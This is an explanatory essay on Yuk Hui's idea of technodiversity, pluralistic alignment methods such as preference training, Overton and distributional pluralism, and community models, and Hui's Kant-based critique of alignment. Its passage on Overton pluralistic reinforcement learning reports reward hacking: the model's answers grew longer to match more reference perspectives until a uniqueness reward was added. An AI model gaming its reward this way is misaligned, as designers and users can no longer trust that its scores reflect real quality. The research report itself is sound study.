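# Technodiversity, pluralistic alignment and culturally localized AI models

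## What does technodiversity mean?

Technodiversity is the coexistence of several kinds of technology, each based on its own understanding of the world, rather than the worldwide spread of one. The idea comes from Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong who first trained as a computer engineer. He has developed it since 2016, mostly using China as his example, and other writers have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers and governments pursue diversity in AI in their own ways. Some work on pluralistic alignment, which means methods that make AI systems represent or serve people's differing values instead of one average. Others build localized models, which are trained or adapted for a particular language, country or culture. Some states also pursue sovereign AI, meaning models, data or computing power under their own control.

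An example connects Hui's idea with these efforts. Suppose a chatbot answers in fluent Korean, uses the right level of politeness for an older person and gives advice about family duties that most Koreans would find sensible. Is it a Korean technology, or the same technology that people use everywhere else, with Korean settings? The answer depends partly on how engineers built it and partly on what counts as a difference between technologies.

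### How engineers make and align a language model

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It generates text by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. A neural network computes the probabilities through a long chain of simple arithmetic, using adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have many billions of weights.

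Pretraining sets the model's weights. The training program takes a passage, has the model predict each next token and computes a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Nobody enters rules of grammar or facts about the world. The model learns whatever patterns help it predict the next token, so the mix of texts matters a great deal, and a model pretrained on little Korean text has little to learn Korean from.

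Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and further training makes it a useful assistant. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Engineers then usually train the model on human preferences, which they collect by having raters pick the better of two answers to the same question. They train a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score *r*, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A scores two points higher. The engineers then adjust the language model toward answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting version. Some laboratories skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, or use another model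 for part of the judging.

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system behave as people intend and in keeping with their values. This definition leaves open whose values these are. They come from the people who write the example answers, the raters, and the guidelines a company gives the raters. Cultural alignment is a narrower term for how closely a model's answers match those of a given country or group, usually measured against survey data.

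A company that wants the Korean chatbot could therefore take an existing general model, continue its pretraining on Korean text, fine-tune it on Korean conversations and pay Korean raters. These steps change the model's weights and so its answers, perhaps a great deal. The model still works by predicting the next token, and the network design, the formula for learning from preferences and the type of chip usually stay the same too. Most engineers would call the product an adaptation. Hui's work bears on whether that description is adequate.

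### The antinomy and cosmotechnics

In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, Hui (2017) poses the problem as an antinomy, Immanuel Kant's term for two contradictory claims that both seem well supported. The thesis is that technology is an anthropological universal: people everywhere make tools, and by doing so they move memory and the work of their organs outside the body. The antithesis is that technology is not universal, because particular cosmologies, or accounts of how the world is ordered and people's place in it, enable and constrain it in ways that go beyond usefulness. On this view there are many cosmotechnics rather than a single technology.

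The thesis owes most to the French palaeontologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who distinguished technical tendencies from technical facts. The invention of the wheel is a tendency, which one could expect of human beings generally. Whether the wheels have spokes is a fact, which depends on countless accidents of the local milieu. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), Hui doubts that the milieu alone can explain why technologies vary or why the pace of invention differs from place to place, and he complains that Leroi-Gourhan rarely discussed cosmology. But he calls it almost impossible to deny that tools extend the body and store memory. In Oliveira's interview with him, *Entrevista com Yuk Hui* (2021), he says that the universal account of technology "is not wrong" as far as the technical tendency goes. He objects to the further assumption that the skills and products of all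 cultures are instances of one thing.

With that concession, the two claims are closer than the word "antinomy" suggests. People everywhere make things, but they do not all understand making in the same way. The remaining dispute is whether the difference in understanding extends to the things themselves. A defender of the thesis can accept every difference in belief and still insist that a wheel is the same thing in every culture. Hui's best reply in the 2016 book is that devices for keeping the calendar resemble one another across cultures but come from different technical lineages and carry different interpretations of time, which shape how they function in daily life. The example is suggestive, but he gives it only a sentence or two, and his opponent would point to the resemblance he admits.

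Cosmotechnics is Hui's name for what the antithesis describes. His 2017 essay gives a preliminary definition, the "unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities", and counts both craft and art among those activities. On this definition, making and using things joins a picture of how the world is ordered with a sense of what one ought to do. Chinese medicine is one of his main examples, because it describes the body with the same principles, such as Yin-Yang and harmony, that Chinese cosmology applies to the world at large. He also cites the anthropologist Tim Ingold on the Cree hunters of north-eastern Canada, who explain that reindeer are easy to kill because the animals offer themselves in good will, so the decision to shoot is never purely a matter of technique for them.

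In Hui's account, modern Western technology has a cosmotechnics too. It rests on what the anthropologist Philippe Descola calls naturalism, which opposes human culture to a nature that culture may master. Hui thinks the myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods for humans, influences this outlook, and he objects to treating Prometheus as a universal figure. In the Chinese stories, Nüwa shapes people out of clay, Fuxi devises the eight trigrams and Shennong invents agriculture and medicine. In them, nobody rebels against heaven, and people owe their skills to the benevolence of ancient sages.

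Hui is aware that this could be read as a comparison of folk tales. In a later interview in *Placing Technology* with the architecture scholars Perera and Koh (2024), he complains that museums present such stories as mere myths and so lose sight of their technical side. For him, a cosmology is a guide to dealing with land, animals and seasons. Cosmic cycles once regulated when people harvested and hunted, whereas satellite clocks now supply both time and position through GPS. He therefore claims that there is no cosmology as such, only cosmotechnics.

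According to Oliveira, Hui uses "technodiversity" for an effort to rediscover many cosmotechnics and their histories. The effort opposes a "mono-technological culture" that colonization, modernization and globalization have produced, and Hui holds this culture responsible for exhausting the earth's resources. The idea combines a claim about the past, that there were many cosmotechnics, with a proposal for the future, that there could again be many. Even very good evidence for the historical claim does not show that the proposal is feasible. Almost everyone now depends on the same power grids and networks, and Hui himself thinks non-European cultures can no longer step out of the global technological condition.

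### What Hui takes from Heidegger and what he rejects

The title of the 2016 book is a response to "The Question Concerning Technology", a 1953 lecture by the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who had also lectured on technology in Bremen in 1949. Heidegger distinguished modern technology from what the Greeks called *technē*. The essence of *technē* was *poiesis*, or bringing something forth, as a potter brings forth a bowl. He called the essence of modern technology *Gestell*, usually translated as enframing. Under enframing, everything that exists appears as "standing reserve", a stock that people can measure, calculate and exploit. For example, a forest appears as a supply of timber and a river as a source of electricity.

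Hui keeps Heidegger's central idea that a technology is more than a set of instruments and involves a way the world appears to people. He also shares Heidegger's alarm, and describes the Anthropocene, the present epoch in which human activity transforms the earth, as standing reserve on a planetary scale. Without Heidegger, the antithesis would only be a remark about local styles of craftsmanship.

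Hui breaks with Heidegger over how many kinds of technology there are. Heidegger recognizes two, Greek *technē* and modern technology, and Hui asks where ancient Indian, Chinese or Amazonian technology belongs. None of these is modern technology, and he sees no good reason to classify them as Greek. Heidegger also wrote in his notebooks of the 1940s that the sciences and technology are necessarily international, while genuine thinking has a home and a people. Hui takes this to mean that Heidegger saw technology as detachable from its cultural source, an assumption Hui rejects in his account of cosmotechnics.

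Heidegger and Hui also disagree about where to look for a way out. Heidegger looked within European, or more precisely Greek and German, thought. Hui believes that Chinese philosophers who rely on Heidegger's analysis have reached an impasse, since it traces the history of a concept that isn't theirs. "I am not Heideggerian", he told Oliveira, and he described Heidegger as an interrogator through whom he tries to set up a conversation between East and West. But a Chinese philosophy of technology that starts from Heidegger's question may still be fundamentally European. Hui raises a similar worry about his use of the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler and answers "not necessarily", because the aim is a new conception of world history in which Western and Asian analyses both have a part. Whether that is enough probably depends on how much the Chinese concepts contribute to his argument once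 he has introduced them.

### Qi, Dao and the butcher's knife

Hui's central concepts are Qi and Dao. Qi (器) means a tool or vessel, and is a different word from the *qi* (氣) that means breath or energy. Dao is the way or path. A classical commentary on the *Book of Changes* places Dao "above forms" and Qi "below forms", and Hui reads the history of Chinese thinking about technology as a series of attempts to unite them. He rejects the easier method of looking up the Chinese words for "technology" because the modern terms, *jishu* and *keji*, are recent coinages made to match Western ones, and he thinks they create the illusion that China always had the same concept.

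Confucian ritual is a fairly clear case of the union. According to the *Book of Rituals*, which devotes a long section to ritual vessels, people can maintain morality only by using these objects properly. The vessel is thus part of the moral act, and someone who replaced it with a more efficient container would have misunderstood its purpose.

Hui gives more space in the 2017 essay to the Daoist illustration, the story of the butcher Pao Ding in the *Zhuangzi*, a classic from around the fourth century BC. When Duke Wen Huei asks about his art, Pao Ding replies that he loves the Dao, which is worth more than skill. When he began he saw the whole bullock, three years later he saw it in parts, and now he works by intuition without using his eyes. He guides the blade along the natural seams, into the hollows between bones and tendons. A good butcher changes his knife once a year because he cuts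 through tendons, and a bad one every month because he cuts through bones. Pao Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years, and it still looks freshly sharpened. The duke says he has now learned how to live.

Hui concludes that perfecting a tool or a skill is not enough to perfect technics, which only Dao can complete. He links the butcher's intuition to the work of Mou Zongsan, a twentieth-century Confucian philosopher. Kant denied that humans can have direct insight into things in themselves, but Mou held that Chinese philosophy recognizes and cultivates this insight.

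Nothing in the story suggests that Pao Ding's knife is specially made, and the clumsy butcher could own an identical one. The two men differ only in how they understand and carry out the work. On this evidence, the same device could belong to two cosmotechnics, and a Korean chatbot with a foreign design might become Korean through the practice around it. Hui cautions that this is only one example from antiquity and that the relation between Qi and Dao has a much longer history.

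After Britain defeated China in the Opium Wars of the mid-nineteenth century, Chinese reformers tried to import Western technology as an instrument while keeping Chinese thought as the foundation. Hui considers this a failure, and an almost Cartesian one, because it treated mind and instrument as separable. The imported technology became the foundation of Chinese life, and the older categories lost their influence. He finds a related weakness in Mou, who wanted Chinese thought to develop modern science out of its own resources but paid little attention to technical objects. If Hui is right about the reformers, a plan to keep the machine and adjust its values deserves suspicion, because it resembles what they tried. The parallel is loose, though, because the reformers imported railways and guns that their society had not made, while a Korean laboratory that trains its own model is making the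 technology itself.

### The limits Hui sets himself

Hui rejects the view, held by some readers, that he is a Chinese nationalist or an opponent of modernity. In the 2017 essay, he writes that his project looks for different technological futures and does not refuse modern technology. He also separates himself there from traditionalists such as René Guénon and Aleksandr Dugin, who treat tradition as a fixed substance. In the 2016 book, he accepts that science has shown many ancient ways of thinking to be full of misconceptions, and he wants to reinvent a cosmotechnics rather than return to belief in an old cosmology. He is especially wary of the Kyoto School, the Japanese philosophers whose wish to overcome Western modernity ended in support for total war, which he calls "metaphysical fascism". He also keeps his distance from postcolonial theory, which he thinks neglects technology.

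Hui uses China as an example and does not give it a privileged place. He told Perera and Koh that he is interested in differences in "worlding", meaning how people build and inhabit a world, and not in national or ethnic identity. He admits that this leaves the problem of relativism unresolved. A state that abuses women can call the abuse its culture and tell outsiders to keep away. Hui thinks a critique of universalism has to face such cases, but he does not say how.

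He described the account in his 2017 essay as "not sufficient to be formulated into a program", and years later he still called it the beginning of an attempt. His concrete illustrations tend to be questions. When Elon Musk's Starlink brought internet access to the Amazon rainforest, he asked whether the people there could have other social networks and other forms of community organization, or would simply become consumers like everyone else. He also remarks that people keep using Facebook and Twitter when they could build something that addresses local problems. These examples suggest a direction, but they don't give an engineer a test for whether a system belongs to another cosmotechnics or merely looks different, which is what one would need to judge the Korean chatbot.

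Hui's later books mostly don't address this gap directly. He followed the 2016 book with *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019), on cybernetics and processes that loop back on themselves, *Art and Cosmotechnics* (2021), and, in 2024, *Post-Europe* and *Machine and Sovereignty*. *Kant Machine* (2026), published in January, reads AI through Kant's philosophy. In ICI Berlin's *Intelligence and Technodiversity* (2026), the organizers of a Berlin symposium held that June noted that his latest book deals with AI without mentioning cosmotechnics or technodiversity, and they made the missing connection their theme.

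Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* reports Hui's objection to asking how machines can follow human norms. In an interview with the Basque magazine Argia, Hui discusses technodiversity alongside biodiversity and the diversity of thought, and asks whether there is a diversity of artificial intelligences. He says there is currently none.

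## How does pluralistic alignment put many values into one model?

Raters who compare a chatbot's answers often disagree, and ordinary preference training turns their disagreement into a single ranking. Researchers in pluralistic alignment want the model to keep more of that disagreement. Suppose the makers of the Korean chatbot show 100 raters a question from a woman with aging parents and a job offer abroad. Answer A encourages her to take the job and arrange care for her parents, and answer B advises her to stay. Sixty raters prefer A and forty prefer B.

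### How training loses the 40%

The formula already given for reward scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. With the woman's question included as x, it is:

P(A ≻ B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here P(A ≻ B | x) is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, r(x, A) is the score of answer A, and exp(r) means e^r. When engineers fit the reward model to the pooled comparisons, the predicted probability matches the observed share of 0.6, so A scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than B.

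A gap of 0.41 between the scores corresponds to a 60/40 split, so the scores still reflect the minority's preference. That preference is lost when engineers train the language model to earn high scores. If the model gives A with probability p and B otherwise, and B scores zero, the expected reward is 0.41 × p. This is largest when p is 1, so the optimal model gives A every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result and calls its extreme form preference collapse. In the paper's example, even a 51/49 split leads to the same outcome, because any lead is enough.

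The usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model can limit this loss, depending on its strength β. The final odds of A against B are the starting odds multiplied by 1.5^(1/β), where 1.5 is the raters' odds of 60 to 40. If the starting model was evenly split and β is 1, the result happens to match the raters' 60/40 split. If β is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the model gives A more than 98% of the time. A starting model that already favoured A by 80 to 20 ends up giving A about 86% of the time even when β is 1.

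Xiao and colleagues stress this last kind of error because it occurs even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. They replace the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over several answers, and prove that the optimum then matches the reward model's preferences, a 60/40 split in this example. In tests on two small models, the change reduced the divergence between the language model and the reward model by 29% and 41%. Those figures don't measure how well the reward model describes the raters.

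Laboratories that train directly on comparisons, without a reward model, don't avoid the problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that in these methods, the score implied for an answer depends on how probable the answer was in the starting model. The score is unreliable for answers that were rare in that model, so a viewpoint that pretraining made rare may be hard to recover later.

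Pooling also hides who disagreed. The same 60% could come from 60 out of 100 people firmly preferring A, or from all 100 leaning slightly towards it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that preference training treats human variation as noise rather than information. To look for the effect in real models, they compared the answers models gave before and after alignment training with people's survey answers. For Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51, where 0 would mean identical proportions. Nearly all the other comparisons went the same way. The models are now old, and because the test covers alignment training as a whole, it can't show how much of the change came from the reward step.

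### What counts as representing many values

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims, and each would give the woman something different. In political science, the Overton window is the range of opinions the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer, meaning any answer that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence or that significant parts of the population would agree with. It would explain the case for going, the case for staying, and any other reasonable answer, such as taking the job for one year. The 60/40 split has no effect on which answers appear. If the window is too wide, a fringe opinion gets as much space as a well-supported one. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that language models were bad at this.

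A steerable model adopts a viewpoint that someone names. If the woman asks for advice from a person who puts duty to parents first, she gets B every time, and if she asks for the view of someone who prizes independence, she gets A. Somebody still has to decide which viewpoints the model may adopt. Broad labels also invite stereotypes. "A Korean view" would be a poor instruction here, since the 60 and the 40 may all be Korean. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models*, Guo, Yao and colleagues write that existing methods often treat values as independent and equally important, whereas psychological theories describe people as ranking some values above others.

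Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Over 1,000 conversations about the same question, the model would give A about 600 times and B about 400 times. This suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but the woman's advice would depend on chance. The model would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues don't recommend this approach for controlled settings such as customer support, and they warn that a single model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions.

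Matching the proportions can also hide errors. Suppose the younger half of the raters prefer A 90% of the time and the older half only 30%, which averages to 60%. A model that swapped the two groups' preferences would still match the overall 60/40 split. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) use a similar example in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* to argue that a claim of pluralism has to name the aim and the people whose preferences define success.

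Their survey covers 70 works, of which 29 meet this standard. Among those 29, every study of Overton pluralism used an undivided population, and none tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup. This is a serious gap for localized models, because a chatbot could reproduce a country's most common answer and give no sign that its people disagree.

### Community models around a main model

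In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) left the main model unchanged and added smaller ones. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, separately on six sets of left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news or social media. For each question, each of the six resulting "community models" first writes a comment.

The next step depends on the aim. For Overton pluralism, the main model receives all six comments and writes one answer that summarizes them. For steering, it picks the comment that best fits the requested viewpoint and bases its answer on that. For distributional pluralism, it computes answer probabilities separately for each comment, and the system averages them, weighting each by its community's share of the population. With two communities of equal size, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for answer A would average to 0.6.

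The system usually did better than a model instructed to reflect diverse views. In one test, the main model had to judge whether a given value supports a course of action, opposes it or could go either way. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 60% to 73% with the system, and to 66% with instructions alone. For Overton pluralism, coverage of the values on a reference list rose by 68.5% on average.

Only about half of the community models' comments could be traced in the final answers, and the main model added about a third of the sentences itself. Its own training therefore still influences which views are kept in the summary. The community models had learned from mostly American text, and they improved the match with national survey answers by 25.8% for the United States and 9.3% for Nigeria. With one version of Llama 2 as the main model, adding the community models made the match with Nigerians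 worse.

Feng and colleagues then added a model trained on texts about African culture, which reduced the distance from Nigerian and Kenyan answers by an average of 6.7%. An Asian model reduced it by 5.2% for Japan and India. This approach avoids retraining the main model, but one model for a whole continent represents its cultures only crudely. Running the extra models also takes more computation, and a hateful group could train its own community model.

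The more recent *VISPA* (2026) replaces the separate community models with value vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to particular values. The system selects the values relevant to a question, shifts the activations towards each one to produce a comment, and combines the comments. The paper reports gains on all three aims, in general questions and in healthcare. The method still relies on someone's list of values, in this case established taxonomies.

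### Rewarding a model for covering more views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train one model to present several viewpoints without being told to. They start from a collection of social situations, each with a list of at least five distinct perspectives. The model learns from examples to write its answer in two parts, a list of perspectives and then a readable summary. It then produces several answers to the same question, an automatic scorer rates each one, and training makes the higher-rated answers in the group more likely.

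The reward depends mainly on coverage, the share of reference perspectives that the answer matches. A second network measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, and each sentence in the answer can match only one reference. Uniqueness, the share of listed perspectives that don't duplicate one another, has a fifth of the weight of coverage, and there is a small reward for correct format. If the woman's question had five reference perspectives and the model listed four, of which three matched and two were near-duplicates, the coverage would be 3/5 and the uniqueness 3/4.

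The uniqueness reward was necessary. Without it, the answers kept growing longer during training, because more text gave the model more chances to match a reference. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way the designers didn't intend. But too much weight on uniqueness lowered coverage. When Fu and colleagues weighted the two rewards equally, the coverage score on questions with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

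With the chosen weights, an open model with eight billion parameters scored 47.2 on the main test of coverage, up from 21.0 before training. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4, when told to give several perspectives, scored 39.2, as did a version of Modular Pluralism rebuilt with a newer main model. But the test questions came from the same collection as the training data. On a separate benchmark, GPT-5.4 with instructions scored slightly higher than the trained model, 0.441 against 0.428. The training may matter mostly for small models, since a strong general model can do much of this when a user asks.

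A language model wrote the original perspectives in the reference lists, and people then reviewed them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may lean towards the values of majority groups. The trained model gets no credit for a perspective missing from the lists, so the method widens the range of answers only within the perspectives already listed.

### Training on the proportions themselves

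The most direct approach to distributional pluralism is to train the model on the share of people who chose each answer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) fine-tunes a Llama model with one billion weights on American survey questions for which these shares are known. The training loss for a question is −Σ P log Q, where P is the share of people who chose an option, Q is the probability the model gives it, and the sum runs over the options. In the woman's case this is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), where q is the model's probability of giving A, and it is smallest when q is 0.6. Preference training fits almost the same expression when it builds the reward model, but it then pushes the language model towards the top score, a step Jo leaves out.

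Jo measured the gap between the model's answers and the public's by how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of options, to make them match. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Training on one topic also helped on nearly all the others, most clearly where the subjects overlap, as with politics and trust in institutions.

Other abilities changed in ways that were hard to predict. The model trained on opinion surveys lost accuracy in nearly all the general-knowledge subjects that Jo reports. A second model, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved in general knowledge but lost much of its creative ability. It left about one in three stories unfinished and told jokes without punchlines. This is a single-author workshop paper on a very small model, so larger models may behave differently. Still, it shows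 that training a model to match a population's proportions can do little harm on the questions used to measure the match but damage other abilities.

### Asking more people

All of these methods need evidence of what people value, and two well-known projects tried to improve that evidence. PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, links survey profiles of 1,500 people from 75 countries with their ratings of answers in live conversations with 21 language models. The profiles keep information that is lost in a pooled 60/40 comparison. PRISM doesn't specify what a model should do with the disagreement, so developers can use the data for any of the three aims or average it in the ordinary way.

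Collective Constitutional AI began at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written list of principles, with a model doing part of the judging. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic trained one model on the resulting public constitution and another on principles the company had written. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test and performed about as well in language and mathematics.

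The public therefore influenced the rules, but the project favoured principles that different groups of voters could accept, and it ended with one constitution for one model. Neither "she should go" nor "she should stay" would be likely to pass such a vote. A principle such as "help people weigh their obligations" might pass, but the people applying it would still have to decide how much weight to give an ageing parent. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes this objection to constitutions in general, because someone or something must still weigh the written principles in each case.

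In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. They used the ratings to study how demographic differences and the design of the training affect a model's behaviour. But project managers and clients often choose which values the labels should prioritize, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. A more diverse group of raters may then only be applying the same instructions.

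### Who decides whose values count

In *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates first-order choices about how to define and implement particular values from second-order choices about who has the authority to make those choices and by what process. In a 2024 talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, she said the first-order choices are what counts as a value, which population supplies the values, how to measure them, and how to combine them and resolve conflicts. She found that developers make these choices somewhat arbitrarily and seldom justify them.

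Her list applies to the woman's question. The chatbot's makers might rate advice for helpfulness or for respect towards parents. They might recruit people in Seoul, Koreans everywhere or anyone who uses the product. They might ask for comparisons, survey answers or written principles, and then average the answers or keep them separate. Each combination could produce a different chatbot, and the makers could call any of them "pluralistic". Kasirzadeh calls the superficial version "pluralistic value-washing", where an appeal to minor variety hides an approach that is still monistic, recognizing only one standard of value. She proposes that developers publish "value cards" that record their choices.

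*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) set out to classify the theories of value in the most cited alignment papers, but so few of them defined human values that it first had to add a question about whether a paper did so at all. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes recording the criteria people use when they choose, in a format called values cards. A comparison between two answers doesn't record these criteria, so it can't distinguish a rater who picks B out of duty from one who picks B because she would miss her parents.

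Social choice theory, the formal study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, offers replies on how to combine values. Sorensen and colleagues propose modelling each member of a chosen "jury" separately and combining their scores with an explicit welfare function:

w = [(1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here jᵢ is the score that juror i gives an answer, n is the number of jurors, and α sets how strongly the function penalizes inequality. At α = 0 the function is the ordinary average. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean is used instead. As α grows, the least satisfied juror counts for more, until only that juror matters. Suppose the 60 jurors who favour going score A at 10 and B at 6, while the other 40 score A at 1 and B at 6. The average is 6.4 for A and 6 for B, so A wins. If only the least satisfied juror counts, the same scores give A 1 and B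 6, so B wins.

This improves on a pooled reward model because people can see the rule and argue about it. But the theory doesn't determine α or who is on the jury. The calculation also assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's. Sorensen and colleagues concede that it assumes people can trade values off on a common scale, which many philosophers who believe in plural values deny.

*Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) describes more political proposals to stop searching for one true moral theory and instead combine individual views fairly when developing the principles. These proposals address the question of authority more directly, but people would have to agree on what a fair procedure is and who gets to take part.

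*The Specification Trap* extends the objection to developers who refuse to rank the values and instead keep every option that no other option beats on all counts. The system must still choose one of those options when it acts, which requires hidden weights, an arbitrary way of breaking ties, or a human judgment each time. I think Overton pluralism largely avoids this problem when the system gives advice, because the woman can read both cases and decide for herself. But an AI agent acting on her behalf has to either accept or decline the job.

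Kasirzadeh also argues that there is no single correct way to implement value pluralism, and that trying to converge on one would contradict pluralism. *Model Plurality* goes further and argues for many meaningfully different models, partly because widely shared models may homogenize the categories in which people think.

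## Is diversity of values the same as diversity of technical systems?

All the pluralistic methods described so far start from an ordinary language model and change the answers it gives. In *Kant Machine*, Yuk Hui argues that it is a mistake even to ask how AI can be made to follow human norms, however many people's norms the engineers include.

### Hui's objection to alignment

He argues in part that there is no single set of norms to follow. In a July 2026 interview summarized by Erasmus University Rotterdam, he points out that norms differ between cultures and even within one country. The raters who disagreed about the woman's job offer might all be Korean. Researchers in pluralistic alignment would accept this, since their field exists because of such differences.

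The more distinctive part comes from Kant, who called agents autonomous if they give themselves laws on the basis of reason. Hui holds that a machine always follows rules that someone else has imposed, so it cannot have moral autonomy. Lee (2026), in *The Thinking Machine*, a response to the book, explains this with one of Kant's examples, the turnspit, a device for rotating meat over a fire. Once wound up, it appears to move by itself, but it is driven by a mechanism that a person put there. Lee thinks the same is true of systems that learn, because training changes a model's weights according to an objective that the model cannot authorize. Even if an engineer programmed in Kant's test of a moral principle, which is whether everyone could act on it, the system would be carrying out a procedure whose authority came from elsewhere.

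Hui therefore proposes a "Kant test" to follow the Turing test, which a machine passes by imitating human conversation well enough. Roome (2026), in a *Book Review* of *Kant Machine*, quotes the test's question: "is a machine capable of being moral?" To pass, a machine would have to do more than talk convincingly about morality. Hui argues that current systems fall short because moral action requires freedom and what Kant called reflective judgment. Determinative judgment applies a principle one already has, while reflective judgment starts from a particular case and looks for a principle that fits it. A chatbot trained on the rule "help people weigh their obligations" applies that rule to the woman's question, but a friend who knew her family might see that none of the usual rules fits.

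These two reasons don't support the conclusion equally well. If a machine can only follow other people's rules, it matters a great deal whose rules they are, which is an alignment question. Kant's argument is a stronger objection to a different hope, that a sufficiently intelligent machine will work out the right norms for itself so that people don't have to choose them.

### Why a deployed system needs norms anyway

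Alignment researchers' best reply is that a system in use has to behave in some way, whether or not it is a moral agent. When the woman asks her question, the chatbot will recommend going, recommend staying, present both options or decline to answer. Its makers have influenced which of these it does, even if they never thought about it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, take a similar attitude to the chess program Stockfish. According to The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, they say that whether Stockfish "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". Stockfish plays winning moves either way. The essay objects that whether AI systems really have wants makes a difference to predictions. That may be true of forecasts about future systems, but it hardly affects the chatbot's advice, because training determines that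 advice whether or not anyone has settled the question of machine consciousness.

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes the practical side of this constraint. A human adviser usually knows who is asking and why, while a model often receives only the text of the question. Its designers don't know whether the user is in a quiet library or a busy casino, so they have to choose defaults that suit the strictest setting. The model would still have defaults even if its designers refused to think about norms.

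Hui has an answer, because the reply only covers systems that somebody has decided to deploy. He says people cannot outsource judgment, either to weapons that select targets or to chatbots that tell people what they want to hear. For some tasks, then, it may be right to leave the decision with people. This is a serious option for weapons, where his objection would most clearly change what engineers build. It offers less guidance on chatbots that people already consult about their parents and their jobs. Roome worries about these users, especially overburdened people who hand difficult moral work to a fluent system. He thinks the book gives them little help because it places moral life almost entirely inside one rational mind and leaves out the communities in which people learn to judge.

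Lee combines the stronger parts of both sides. He agrees with Hui that alignment cannot be a neutral encoding of values that everybody shares, but he still regards alignment as a real subject, a "political organization of conduct" that concerns how people negotiate norms and hold the responsible institutions to account. This version does not require the machine to be autonomous. Lee also warns that appeals to national or cultural values risk treating a divided community as uniform, a warning that applies directly to localized models.

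### A theory without agreement on values

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names, accept Hui's first reason and build a theory of alignment on it. They think much of the field assumes, without saying so, that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would arrive at the same values, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. Their main example is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should aim for humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

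Leibo and colleagues call convergence an "axiom" by analogy with geometry. Replacing Euclid's assumption about parallel lines with a different one gives an equally consistent geometry for curved surfaces, and they suspect that a theory of AI safety can likewise drop convergence and remain coherent. They also doubt that convergence is true, since some disagreements persist however much education, information and time people have. They ask instead how people who disagree can live together. Courts, legislatures and ordinary conventions already make this possible. For example, members of opposing parties can pass a law by following the rules of the chamber, without adopting one another's values.

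Leibo and colleagues go further than most alignment researchers by applying this to knowledge as well as values. One community may be persuaded by repeated experiments, another by sacred texts or the judgment of elders, and they regard all of these as norms that vary between societies. Hui makes a similar point in Argia's *I don't think we can get a fairer world by collecting more data*, where he denies that there is any pure, universal logic. Leibo and colleagues even reject the usual distinction between fact and opinion, though they keep a practical version of it by separating disputes that better information might resolve from disputes between incompatible worldviews. Without that version, their theory would have trouble explaining why some beliefs about engineering produce more reliable bridges than others.

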